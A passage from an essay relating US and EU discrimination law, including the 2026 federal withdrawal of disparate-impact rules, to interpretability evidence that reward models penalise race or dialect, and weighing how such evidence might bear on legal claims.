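US law distinguishes disparate treatment, which means treating someone worse because of a protected attribute, from disparate impact. Under the employment provisions of the Civil Rights Act, disparate impact arises when a neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected class, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. A reward model that lowers a score through a race variable is doing something that resembles disparate treatment, while one that penalizes a dialect because the model treats it as informal is closer to disparate impact.

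The match with disparate treatment is loose, mainly because disparate treatment concerns intent. An employer might use a biased model without knowing it, so a variable in the network doesn't establish the employer's intent. An employer who chose a dialect penalty to exclude Black applicants would be intentionally discriminating, even if the model had no race variable. A bonus that corrects for the effects of a name could also count as disparate treatment. Treating people differently is sometimes lawful, as in the synagogue example.

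EU law makes a similar distinction. Under its Race Equality Directive of 2000, direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably than another person in a comparable situation on grounds of racial or ethnic origin. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts people of one origin at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. The definition of direct discrimination doesn't mention intent, so it is somewhat closer to the idea of a causal route. Deciding whether the exception for indirect discrimination applies is much like deciding whether formality is a resolving variable.

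In the United States, federal agencies withdrew much of their support for disparate-impact claims during 2026. On June 9, the Justice Department announced an opinion that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) guidelines on these claims are unconstitutional. Under the opinion, employers need only show that a practice is reasonable, is useful or helps serve a valid business purpose. People who challenge a practice must prove that it directly caused the unequal outcome and identify an equally effective alternative with less unequal results.

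Other departments also dropped their disparate-impact rules. The Transportation Department rescinded its regulation in June (Claims Journal, *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation*, 2026), and the Education Department rescinded its rule in July (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026). The health department eliminated its disparate-impact standard in a final rule (KFF, *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination*, 2026). In late October, the EEOC rescinded its 2012 guidance on arrest and conviction records. It also plans to withdraw its long-standing guidelines on selection procedures. The National Law Review reported that a final rule was projected for November 2026, to take effect in January 2027.

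Disparate impact is still part of US law. Epstein Becker Green notes that the Justice Department's opinion binds only the EEOC, and National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) adds that private and state-law claims remain available.

These laws govern decisions about people, such as whom to hire. A reward model usually doesn't make such decisions, but scores text to train another model, the policy. To connect a route in the reward model with a hiring decision, someone would have to show that the route changed the policy and that the policy changed the decision. The connection is much more direct if an organisation uses the reward scores to rank applicants.

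It is unclear whether courts or legal scholars would accept patching or erasure results as proof of disparate treatment. The test in the 1996 ruling that Pearl quotes concerns the employer's action, so an experiment on the decision addresses it more directly than one on activations. Internal evidence might be more useful for finding the alternative that the Justice Department's opinion requires, since a plaintiff could point to an edit that narrows the gap without making the model less accurate.

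The route might also bear on intent. *DOJ Opinion Says EEOC's Title VII Rules on Disparate Impact Are Unconstitutional* (Religion Clause, 2026) quotes a passage in which the opinion contrasts the EEOC's approach with one that imposes liability only when unequal effects strongly suggest intentional discrimination. If courts took that narrower approach, a route through race could strengthen the case against a developer who knew about it and kept the model, while a route through formality could weaken the case, even if the applicants lost just as many points.
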